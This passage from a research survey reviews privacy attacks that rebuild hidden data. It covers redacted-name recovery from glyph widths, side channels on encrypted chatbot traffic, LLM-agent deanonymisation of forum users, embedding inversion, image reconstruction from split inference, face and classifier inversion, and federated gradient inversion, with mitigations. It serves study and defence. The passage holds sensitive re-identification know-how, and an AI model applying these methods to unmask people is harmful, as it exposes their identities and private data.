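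*mmWave-Whisper* (Basak, Padarthi and Gowda, 2024), an earlier radar study of phone earpieces, prints some of its transcripts beside the true sentences. One speaker said "his constancy to her was now rewarded", and the system produced "her consciousness of her was now in order". Another sentence ended "the throne was assaulted with gold", but the transcript had "the home was felt in his voice". That second transcript counts as 61.5% accurate, well above the system's average of 44.74%, but anyone who relied on it would get the meaning entirely wrong.

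A recogniser may produce text even when a recording contains no usable speech. Chae and Son found that theirs invented long transcripts for unintelligible sound. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) distinguishes such made-up content from phonetic errors, in which the recogniser replaces a word with one that sounds like it. Phonetic errors at least give a reader some clue to what was said.

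Programs that restore the sound itself have the same problem. *ReverbMiipher* (2025) describes generative restoration as a form of posterior sampling and warns that the words or the speaker's voice may change as a result. *ArtiFree* (2025) reports that diffusion models can insert or replace speech sounds and add breathing that was not in the recording. It also reports that common quality scores overrate the output because they reward naturalness. These errors seem more dangerous than a bad transcript because a listener who hears a natural voice say something incriminating has little reason to suspect that a model supplied the words.

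Running several speech recognisers and keeping the words they agree on helps only somewhat. Chhaglani and colleagues tried this on 30 filtered clips. Under the lightest of three filter settings, at least two recognisers agreed on 42 words, and 32 of them were correct. Under the strictest, they agreed on 17, and only eight were correct. Agreement was least reliable where the filter hid the most, probably because the recognisers have learned many of the same patterns in English.

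### Tests of voice anonymisation

Voice anonymisation replaces the speaker's voice but keeps the words. The usual test measures how well an attacker can tell whether an anonymised recording and another recording come from the same person. The score is the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate when it is set to miss true matches as often as it accepts false ones. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains that 0% means the attacker identified everyone and 50% means it was guessing. In the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring competition, the attacker has the anonymisation program and trains on speech anonymised with it.

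That attacker was too weak. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to build better ones, and the best cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44% relative to the standard attacker. A system that had scored 40% would drop to between about 22% and 30%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that the rates fell substantially for all seven anonymisation systems tested and that the systems' ranking changed. Some of the earlier good scores reflected attackers that coped poorly with new data, so a buyer who had chosen the top system might not have chosen the one that protected speakers best.

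Even tests with the stronger attacks don't establish how safe a speaker is. A real attacker may train on other speech data and do better. As with faces, the number of people searched also matters. With an equal error rate of 25%, an attacker would wrongly accept about 250 of 1,000 strangers. Anonymisation also preserves the words, so it can't protect a speaker who mentions their own name, employer or street.

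## Can language models fill in redacted or encrypted text?

A language model can always fill a gap with a plausible word, but the word is often wrong. Researchers have recovered hidden names and sentences mainly when another clue, such as the exact width of a blacked-out name or the sizes of encrypted packets, had already narrowed the candidates. Removing names from a text also protects people less than it used to. In a 2026 test, an AI agent identified 67% of 338 people from summaries of their online posts, after researchers had removed names and links.

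### How the candidates narrow

Let w be the hidden word, c the text around it, and m whatever trace of the word survives, such as its width. Then, by Bayes' rule,

p(w | c, m) ∝ p(m | w) · p(w | c)

The language model supplies the prior probability of a word given its context, p(w | c). The likelihood, p(m | w), comes from the trace left by redaction or encryption and is zero for every word of the wrong width or length.

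Knowing only the lengths of missing words usually leaves far too many candidates to identify them. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who has two things, where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so almost 800,000 pairs fit. If the previous sentence is about a farm, a model can rank "goat" and "horse" above "sofa" and "piano", although both pairs fit the lengths.

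Outside knowledge can narrow the list further. If an attacker knows that a hidden name belongs to one of 40 employees, they can rule out every other name, however well it fits the sentence.

### Blacked-out names in PDFs

Some redacted text can be recovered without any guessing, because the software draws a black box over the words but leaves them in the file, where anyone can select and copy them. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) found that two of 11 redaction tools did this. They also found 6,541 names hidden this way in a public archive of US court documents.

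Their main finding is that a redaction can leak information even when it removes the text. Most fonts give letters different widths, and most tools leave a gap as wide as the deleted word so that the rest of the line stays in place. An attacker can therefore rule out every word of the wrong width. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, so an attacker can't tell from the gap which of them was deleted, but can rule out "cat".

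When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it makes tiny corrections to the positions of letters, and each correction depends on the letters before it. If someone later blacks out a name, the positions of the letters after it still contain information about the name.

Bland and colleagues measured the leak by simulating redactions in *New York Times* text. They drew surnames from a list of 151,671, in proportion to how common each name is among voters in three US states. A surname drawn this way has 13.1 bits of uncertainty. The attacker guesses the most common surname that fits the redaction.

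| Font and software | Bits leaked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no corrections | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no corrections | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Without the document, the best guess for a surname would be Smith, which fewer than one in 100 Americans have. In Courier, where all letters have the same width, the gap leaks only 2.7 bits of information. Full names are harder to guess than surnames, and the best success rate for them was 38%.

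The results on real documents were much weaker. Bland and colleagues tried about seven million names and variants on 769 vulnerable redactions in US government documents, and only three redactions had a single match. More than half had no match at all. Among the rest, the median number of matches was 494 in one collection and 1,081 in the other. They also tested two court redactions whose true names they knew, and picking the most common matching name would have identified the wrong person both times. The true name was the 14th most common of 24 matches in one case and the 127th of 210 in the other.

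These attacks ranked names by how common they are instead of using a language model, because Bland and colleagues found the models of the time too imprecise. A current model might do better when the surrounding text describes the person. But the attack is most dangerous when the attacker already has a short list of possible names. If the name must belong to a member of Congress, for example, the width of the redacted text may leave only one possibility.

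The safest fix is to replace the name in the original document before making the PDF, as the US National Security Agency advises. Turning the page into an image helps less. In one test, it reduced the leaked information from about 11 bits to about 8.

### Chatbot replies behind encryption

Encrypted chatbot traffic can also leak the length of hidden text. A chatbot usually sends its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Encryption hides the letters, but a longer token still makes a larger packet. Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi, can therefore work out each token's length.

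Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to translate these lengths into English. One copy of the model reconstructed the opening sentence of a reply, and another reconstructed each later sentence using the sentence before it. They tested the method on 10,000 replies from GPT-4.

| What the method recovered | Opening sentence | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly the right topic | 54.5% | 38.0% |
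| Nearly the same meaning | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| The exact wording | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The study reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%, but these figures apply only to opening sentences. The standard for inferring a topic was also loose. In one case counted as a success, the original sentence was about alcohol harming liver function, but the reconstruction had it harming sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about drinking but would have been wrong about the medical problem.

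Most of the success depended on training the model on text in the chatbot's style. A model trained on general web text instead of GPT-4 replies identified the topic of 5% of opening sentences, and GPT-4 itself, given the lengths as a puzzle, identified the topic of 0.07%. The lengths contained the same information in every case. Chatbots often begin with stock phrases, which a model can learn to recognise from their lengths, but these phrases are the least private part of a reply.

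On real traffic from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, the attack correctly identified the topic of 18% to 53% of opening sentences. It did worst on a service that sent tokens in pairs. The attack recovers the chatbot's reply, not the user's question, though the reply often repeats the question.

### Topics from packet size and timing

Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths, but the size and timing of packets can still reveal the topic. Using only this information, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers for 28 commercial language models to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from 11,716 unrelated questions. The classifiers did not recover any words. For 17 of the models, they scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% when every question about money laundering ranks above all the unrelated ones.

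Real surveillance would be harder, because few people ask about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or assumed 10,000 other conversations for each target and projected that, for 17 models, an attacker could find a fifth of the targets with no false alarms.

Their test was too small to establish this. For four of those models, the projected share of flagged conversations that were really about money laundering fell from 100% to 10.5% if the attacker tried to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce exactly that drop. So "no false alarms" means none in a few thousand conversations, while a real network may carry millions. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

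In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted prompts into six categories, such as code generation and summarisation, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. The accuracy may be lower for new prompts, because this was a closed-world test with only ten different prompts in each category, on models that the researchers ran themselves.

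*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious attack that tries to recover both sides of the conversation. The attacker is assumed to have access to the same application as the victim and to collect sample conversations in advance. The system finds samples whose traffic resembles the victim's, and a language model uses them to write a conversation that fits the victim's traffic. On medical and legal applications, the paper reports recovering an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. It counts a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so a successful one may still contain the wrong diagnosis. Specialised applications also make guessing easier because their users tend to ask similar things.

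Providers have responded mainly with padding, which adds random characters so that packet size no longer matches token length. Cloudflare adopted it after Weiss and colleagues' work. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, but some providers declined and others never replied. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each token.

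Padding only partly hides the pattern. On one model hosted by Microsoft, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think current attacks probably can't exploit the remaining pattern in practice. That may be too optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues report that their attack works despite existing defences, and they found full protection in only one of seven common set-ups. Sending the whole reply at once would hide the token lengths, but users would have to wait for it.

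The attacks are also hard to run. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that an observer needs access to the network path and separately trained models for each provider, and still gets only a probable answer.

### Masked names in court rulings and medical notes

When a court replaces a name with a placeholder, the published text does not show the name's width or length, so an attacker has only the context and outside knowledge. For *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to test whether language models could name the people in 7,673 anonymised rulings. The models identified one person. When the researchers tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising cases, it replied that the name was not in the text.

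The models did far better on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. Given the first 1,000 characters and five guesses, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of people. This measure is generous because "Max Orwell" would count as a match for George Orwell. Still, some other models did worse than a program that guessed names at random.

Wikipedia's subjects are much better known than most people in court rulings, and their biographies were probably in the training data. To test whether outside information could help models identify the people in rulings, Nyffenegger and colleagues used seven rulings they had already linked to news reports by hand. The models identified nobody from the rulings alone. The researchers then had a program search about 1,700 news articles and give the most relevant passages to GPT-4, which named five of the seven people, but only one by full name.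 They had made the search easier by collecting about 100 relevant articles for each ruling.

Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023, but current models can search the web themselves.

The evidence on medical notes is more limited, partly because researchers can't freely experiment on real patients. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) used 298 synthetic notes about 85 invented patients and varied how much the attacker already knew. At one level, the attacker had 1,146 patient records, including those of the 85 patients. At the highest level, the attacker also had the original version of the note to be re-identified. Success at that level would show that the attacker can find a matching document, not that a model can work out a stranger's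 identity from a note.

### Identifying the author of an anonymous text

A person's writing can identify them even if it never mentions their name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, account names and links from the summaries. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of the 338 correctly and named the wrong person for 25. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

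These people were probably easier to find than most, since they had not tried to hide. A test on people who expected some privacy was less successful. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and it named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had no official list to check against.

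Lermen and colleagues measured accuracy on a larger scale by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their system compared embeddings to make a shortlist, then a language model chose a candidate and rated its confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

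People who write more are easier to identify. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. With the threshold set so that 90% of matches were right, they correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more in common.

In all these matching tests, the right account was among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues also estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the attack would still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its matches correct. To achieve this, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no account in the pool. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure such a low rate.

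Patients face a similar risk. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Xin and others on medical records and chatbot conversations from which commercial tools had removed personal identifiers. An attacker with some outside information could still infer sensitive facts from what remained.

### Clues in the text or recall of training data?

A model may identify someone by combining clues in the text or by recalling a page about them from its training data. Recall is mainly a risk for people who were already well documented when the model was trained. A model that combines clues and can also search the web can identify anyone who has left enough traces online, including people who first appeared there after training.

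The studies only partly separate memorisation from reasoning. When Nyffenegger and colleagues reworded the Wikipedia biographies, the average score of five strong models fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. So the models did not depend on exact wording, but they could still have recalled facts about the person. Lermen and colleagues found that letting the model reason for longer raised the share of accounts it found from 36.0% to 45.1%, with 99% of its matches correct in both cases. They take this as evidence that memorisation alone can't explain the results. The evidence is fairly weak, because longer reasoning might also help a model retrieve what it has memorised.

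The test on seven Swiss rulings was small, but it separates the two more clearly. GPT-4 named nobody without the news articles and five people with them, so the names must have come mostly from the articles. A larger test could use people who had no public presence until after the model's training ended.

### Is a good guess a leak?

One could object that a correct guess from public context is not a leak. If a village has only one surgeon, a reader who sees "the village surgeon" in a document can work out the name without a language model. Lermen and colleagues accept that their system uses the same clues as a skilled investigator.

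The objection fits the baseline rule described earlier, since the width of a black box adds no information if the context already reveals the name. But it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. An investigator might need hours to identify one person, while an attacker paying $1 to $4 an attempt could try 1,000 anonymous accounts for a few thousand dollars. Confidence ratings also let the attacker discard doubtful matches and act on the rest.

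A correct match can also reveal information that was not public before. For example, a newspaper may name a defendant whose illness is described only in the anonymised ruling. Anyone who links the two documents learns about the named person's illness. This seems to be a privacy loss, even though every clue was public.

Publishers can check for such links before releasing a document. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) presents its attack as a way to improve the removal of personal details, and Nyffenegger and colleagues urge courts to run similar checks regularly. Courts would need to repeat them on rulings they have already published, because the models and the public information about the people involved keep changing.

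## Can the original data be rebuilt from embeddings and model outputs?

Researchers have recovered short texts word for word from embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent data. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) reported exact recovery of 47.4% of health-related instructions, each about a sentence long, from the embeddings of a commercial OpenAI model. Reconstructions of longer passages usually lose the exact wording but still reveal the topic. Attackers can also recover images if they obtain the much larger set of numbers that a phone sends to a server partway through a calculation. A face recovered from a classifier, however, shows what the classifier associates with a person and is not a copy of an actual photograph.

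### Why organisations store embeddings

A keyword search for "heart attack" misses a medical note that mentions only "myocardial infarction". A search that compares embeddings can find the note because the two phrases have similar embeddings. Many chatbots look up documents this way before they answer. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes vector databases, which store and search embeddings, as standard infrastructure for such systems.

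Many organisations store their embeddings in a database rented from another company. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the data owner sends only embeddings, and the service returns the position of the matching document. The service never handles the text, which seems to protect privacy. Elaasar and Lopes add that some organisations may keep only embeddings in order to comply with rules on storing less personal data.

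An attacker can still get the embeddings through a breach or a dishonest employee. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites work showing that even deleted embeddings can stay in a search index, and remain open to attack, until someone rebuilds the index.

An embedding can't discard much and still be useful. If a doctor searches for a patient with kidney failure and a penicillin allergy, the right note has to be closer to the query than thousands of similar notes, so its embedding has to reflect both facts. Training doesn't require the model to preserve every word, but an embedding has more than enough room for a short text. An embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need at most 480.

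### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Let φ be the embedding model, or encoder, and e the embedding of an unknown text. The attacker looks for the text x̂ whose own embedding is closest to e:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues built Vec2Text, which improves a guess in steps. One model makes the first guess from the embedding e. The program embeds that guess and compares the result with e, and a second model uses the difference to correct the text. The cycle then repeats.

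One example text describes the painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first reconstruction got his name right but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. After four rounds, the reconstruction matched the original exactly.

In up to 50 rounds, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an openly available encoder. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the test and got 94%. The comparison step is essential. In one experiment, a version that embedded each new guess got 52% of passages exactly right, while one that edited its guesses without embedding them got 4.2%. Starting from random tokens instead of the usual first guess worked almost as well. So the embedding determined the answer, and the language prior mainly helped the search reach it.

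The attacker can also often tell when a reconstruction is correct, which is rarely possible with a blurred face or a blacked-out name. Morris and colleagues treat a guess as certainly correct when its embedding has a similarity of exactly 1 to the original, because two different texts very rarely share an embedding. A near match is much weaker evidence. The second guess about Gass scored 0.99 but had the wrong birthday and town.

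Names can often be recovered from embeddings. Morris and colleagues embedded the first 32 tokens of hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced patients' names with invented ones. Their method, Vec2Text, recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the excerpts exactly. It could also produce a plausible but wrong name, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson". Seputis and Langerak tested passwords from an old leak, which are hard to predict from ordinary language patterns. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from an OpenAI model's embeddings.

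### Inversion without a new model for each encoder

Vec2Text needs a separately trained pair of models for every encoder. Training the first version took five million texts with their embeddings and about two days on four graphics processors. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, introduced ZSInvert, which works without training new models for each encoder. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the program keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The program then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. Finally, a small correction model improves the wording. A correction model trained on one encoder also worked for three others.

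ZSInvert takes about 90 seconds per text, but the results are rougher. Its reconstructions of 32-token passages scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. The reconstruction of an email congratulating someone on a promotion to "MD" was barely grammatical, but it included the congratulations, the promotion and the title.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the more realistic danger, since someone who steals a company's database wants the confidential information in it, not the exact wording. They reconstructed emails from the energy company Enron and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 classified 82% to 92% of them as leaks, depending on the encoder. "Any information" is a low bar, and the study had no comparison with reconstructions of unrelated emails. The Enron emails have also been public for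 years, so the language model may have been trained on some of them. The examples still support the main point, because they contain specific details such as the name of a county. ZSInvert also worked with small amounts of noise in the embeddings, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that removes such noise first.

### The test of commercial embeddings

Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

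| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| General instructions, reworded | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. Many such prompts follow a common pattern, like "What are the symptoms of...", and Elaasar and Lopes suggest that this may have helped reconstruction. They ran no control without the embeddings, so we can't tell how much the embedding contributed and how much came from the language prior, the model's knowledge of common phrasing. The prior alone could not have produced many exact matches, because a guess made without the embedding would match only prompts that happened to have the same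 wording. The embedding probably identified the disease, and the prior supplied the usual way of asking about it.

The weaker results on code should give a software company little reassurance, because the attack was trained on passages from web pages and a reconstruction with a single wrong bracket counts as a miss.

A determined attacker could probably do better in every category. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9% of their texts from the same encoder. The two studies used different texts and training data, but Elaasar and Lopes also searched less thoroughly, allowing five rounds of correction instead of 50 and following only one candidate at a time. They trained each attack once, so small differences between the encoders may be due to chance.

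### Longer documents

Eighty characters is about a dozen words, and we can infer little about a whole page from a success rate for single sentences. An embedding stays the same size however long the text is, so it has less room for each word of a longer text, and one wrong word prevents an exact match.

Vec2Text recovers far fewer texts exactly as they get longer. On an older OpenAI encoder, it recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those of about 81. The longer reconstructions still contained most of the original words, scoring 84 out of 100 for word overlap. Morris and colleagues did not test texts of more than 128 tokens. Vec2Text also works best when trained for the length of the text being reconstructed. When Seputis and Langerak ran the 128-token version on 32-token texts, it recovered 4.8% of them.

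In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of measurement on texts of up to 256 tokens. A language model computes a list of numbers at every token it reads, and the last list depends on everything before it. They cite a proof that different texts always give a language model different internal states, so in principle the text is recoverable. In practice, the share of words they recovered from the last list fell from about 60% for 8 tokens to 36% for 64. With a smaller model, it fell from 46% for 16 tokens to 30% for 128, and stayed there for 256. They recovered the topic much better, scoring at least 0.68 out of 1 even for the longest texts. The method failed when they trained it on lists paired with unrelated texts, so it was not simply writing plausible Wikipedia prose.

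A reconstruction that keeps a passage's topic but loses its wording can state false facts. One passage introduced the 18 foreign-language films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. Its reconstruction got every number wrong, giving 14 films and the 80th awards. Such errors would matter much more in a blood test.

Many systems split long documents into passages and embed each one separately, so passage length matters more than document length. Suppose a report consists of ten passages of about 81 tokens each, and the attack has an independent 8% chance of recovering each one exactly. The attacker has practically no chance of recovering the whole report, but a 57% chance of recovering at least one passage word for word.

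Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same precautions as the text itself. This seems right for deciding who may have access, because the topic of a medical or legal document is often what needs to be kept secret. However, it overstates how much of a long passage an attacker can recover today.

### Images sent part-way through a model

Large image models are too demanding for many phones. In split inference, the phone runs the first layers of the model on a photograph and sends the intermediate result, rather than the photograph, to a server, which runs the remaining layers.

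*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) tested whether the server could rebuild the original picture. Its main target was a 12-layer version of CLIP, a widely used image model. For a picture 224 pixels square, each layer produces 197 lists of 768 numbers, or about 151,000 numbers in total. The picture has about as many colour values, so a layer's output is far richer than a single text embedding.

DRAG uses Stable Diffusion as its prior and works much like diffusion posterior sampling, with the phone's layers as the forward model. The attacker needs a complete copy of those layers, which is often realistic because many products use public models unchanged.

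GLASS, a 2023 method, uses a GAN as its prior, and the attacker has to choose a GAN that suits the pictures. In the comparison, GLASS used a GAN trained on faces for the face photographs and one trained on a broad collection of objects and scenes for the rest. A third method, LM, used no pretrained image model. The scores below come from a separate model that measures how similar two pictures are, where 1 means identical.

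| Where the phone stops | DRAG | DRAG with a bedroom model | GLASS | LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| After layer 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| After layer 6 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| After layer 9 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| After layer 12 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

In the early layers, the activations determine the image so closely that LM works best, and a diffusion model trained only on images of bedrooms does as well as Stable Diffusion. By the last layer, the choice of prior makes a large difference. Jia and colleagues found the same with badly damaged photographs.

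DRAG did about as well as GLASS on faces and better on other pictures, so an attacker no longer has to know what kind of photograph to expect. However, the test used only ten pictures from each of three collections. The scores also measure general resemblance, so they don't show whether a stranger's face or the text on a letter was reconstructed correctly.

### Faces from templates

A face recognition system usually stores an embedding of each enrolled face, called a template, and compares new photographs with it. A good template is nearly the same for every photograph of one person, whatever the lighting or expression. It therefore keeps the features that identify the person but loses much of the detail specific to each photograph.

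An attacker who inverts a face template can expect a likeness of the person, but the pose, hair and background come largely from the generative model's prior. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) traces such attacks back to a 2018 method and reports that the latest ones, which use GANs or diffusion models, produce realistic faces that reliably pass face verification. One of them, Arc2Face, was trained on millions of faces from the web. Other attacks work without the template, by submitting one image after another and using the system's similarity scores to move closer to the target.

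A reconstructed image that passes face verification is a serious problem for systems that unlock doors or accounts, because people can't replace their faces as they can a password. Passing is weaker evidence that a friend would recognise the picture, because the attack steers the image towards whatever the recognition software measures. A fairer test would use different software and a different photograph of the same person.

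### Why a typical face is not a photograph

A classifier gives even less away about any particular photograph. Suppose a company trains one to recognise its employees. Given a photograph, it returns a confidence score for each name. In model inversion, the attacker has a name and wants the face. With a GAN as the prior, the search is

ẑ = argmax over z of [log p(k | G(z)) + log p(z)]

where G(z) is the face that the GAN draws from the random numbers z, and p(k | G(z)) is the classifier's confidence that this face belongs to person k. The second term keeps the search among faces that the GAN is likely to draw.

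No term in the formula refers to a particular photograph. If the classifier trained on 50 pictures of a woman, some with glasses and some without, all 50 should score highly, and so should new pictures of her. The search returns one of these many high-scoring faces. The classifier can reveal that she has a narrow chin if that feature helps distinguish her from her colleagues. The GAN has to fill in the features that don't help, based on what it learned about other people.

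How much this harms her depends on what the class represents. If each class is one person, the typical face may well look like her, and someone who knew only her name could learn roughly what she looks like. If the class is "smiling" or "over 60", the typical face is not that of any real person. Either way, the attacker has not recovered the photo of her in a hospital bed that was in the training set. Showing that the model had leaked that photo would require the retraining test for memorisation described earlier.

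### What the attacker needs

Vec2Text and ZSInvert both require queries to the encoder that produced the embedding. This requirement offers little protection, because many companies use the same few commercial encoders and anyone can pay to query them. Hiding the encoder's name may not help. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that an outsider can identify the encoder from the documents a search system returns for unusual queries, such as strings of random letters. The outsider needs the same public documents as the search system and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one.

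*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that information about a text can be recovered from its embedding without access to the original encoder. Different encoders arrange texts in broadly similar patterns, so the paper's method, vec2vec, can learn to translate a large collection of embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one. ZSInvert can then reconstruct text from the translated embeddings. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of 50 Enron emails.

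This attack needs many embeddings. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown encoder worked nearly as well as a million, but 10,000 were far too few. The attack was also much weaker on medical records. Jha and colleagues compared each translated record with a list of diseases. At least one of the ten closest diseases was correct for 9% to 36% of records when the encoders were built on different underlying models, compared with 76% to 100% when they used the right encoder.

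| Attack | What the attacker must obtain | Access to the original model | Other data or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | An embedding | Queries | Millions of texts to embed |
| ZSInvert | An embedding | Queries | A general language model |
| vec2vec with ZSInvert | Tens of thousands of embeddings | None | Texts in the same language and another encoder |
| DRAG | The numbers sent to the server | A full copy of the phone's layers | A general image model |
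| Face template inversion | A template, or similarity scores | Varies by method | Many photographs of faces |
| Classifier inversion | A name or class label | Confidence scores | A GAN trained on other faces |

For text, the stored embeddings are usually the hardest thing for an attacker to get. An organisation therefore gains more from controlling who can copy its database than from keeping its choice of encoder secret.

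## Can training data be rebuilt from federated learning updates?

Training data can sometimes be rebuilt from federated learning updates, depending mostly on whether the server's operator follows the rules. In one test, an operator who tampered with the model recovered all 2,048 of a participant's records exactly. Operators who only study the updates have recovered pictures mainly when the pictures were small or few, or when the model was small and untrained. Generative priors make the recovered pictures look more realistic, but some of the realistic detail was not in the originals.

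### What a participant sends

The server sends every participant the same model. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, a participant computes one gradient from a batch of its data and sends it back. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), real systems typically build on FedAvg instead, in which the participant trains for several steps and returns the changed model. The server's operator can subtract the old model from the new one, but this gives only the total change, not the separate steps.

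In the terms used so far, the update is the measurement and the training calculation is the forward model. The operator knows most of that calculation because it supplied the model.

The simplest case shows why an update carries traces of the data. A neuron in the first layer of a basic network multiplies each value in a record by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. If only one record x activates the neuron, then

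gradient for the weights = (gradient for the bias) × x

so dividing the first gradient by the second gives the record exactly. Suppose the record is a person aged 40 with an income of 30,000, and the gradient for the bias is 0.5. The gradients for the two weights are then 20 and 15,000, and dividing by 0.5 returns 40 and 30,000.

If the batch also includes a second person, aged 60 with an income of 50,000, whose bias gradient is also 0.5, the participant sends the batch averages, which are 25, 20,000 and 0.5. The division then gives a 50-year-old earning 40,000, who isn't in the batch. Large batches are harder to attack mainly because the operator has to separate mixtures like this one.

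### Searching for data that fit

Modern image models rarely allow such a neat division, so most attackers search for the data. This is gradient inversion, and the usual objective is

x̂ = argmin over x of d(∇L(x), g)

where g is the observed update, ∇L(x) is the update that a guess x would produce, and d measures the distance between them. In words, the attacker looks for an input whose update resembles the one the participant sent. The search usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace this objective to 2019 and find that it has hardly changed since.

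Most studies also assume that the attacker knows the label of each picture, because labels are often easy to work out from a single gradient. A label can itself be private, such as a diagnosis when a hospital trains a model to recognise diseases.

A reconstructed image can be wrong even when its gradient closely matches the true image's. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) shows several such images, including some with the right pieces in the wrong places.

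A generative prior can rule out many of these false solutions. As in the attacks on face classifiers, the attacker searches over the random numbers z that go into a generator G:

ẑ = argmin over z of d(∇L(G(z)), g)

The search is much smaller because z usually has far fewer values than the picture. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) used an early version of this approach in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*. Their attack first searches for the best z, then adjusts the generator itself so that it can produce pictures it couldn't produce before.

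### When the update hardly matters

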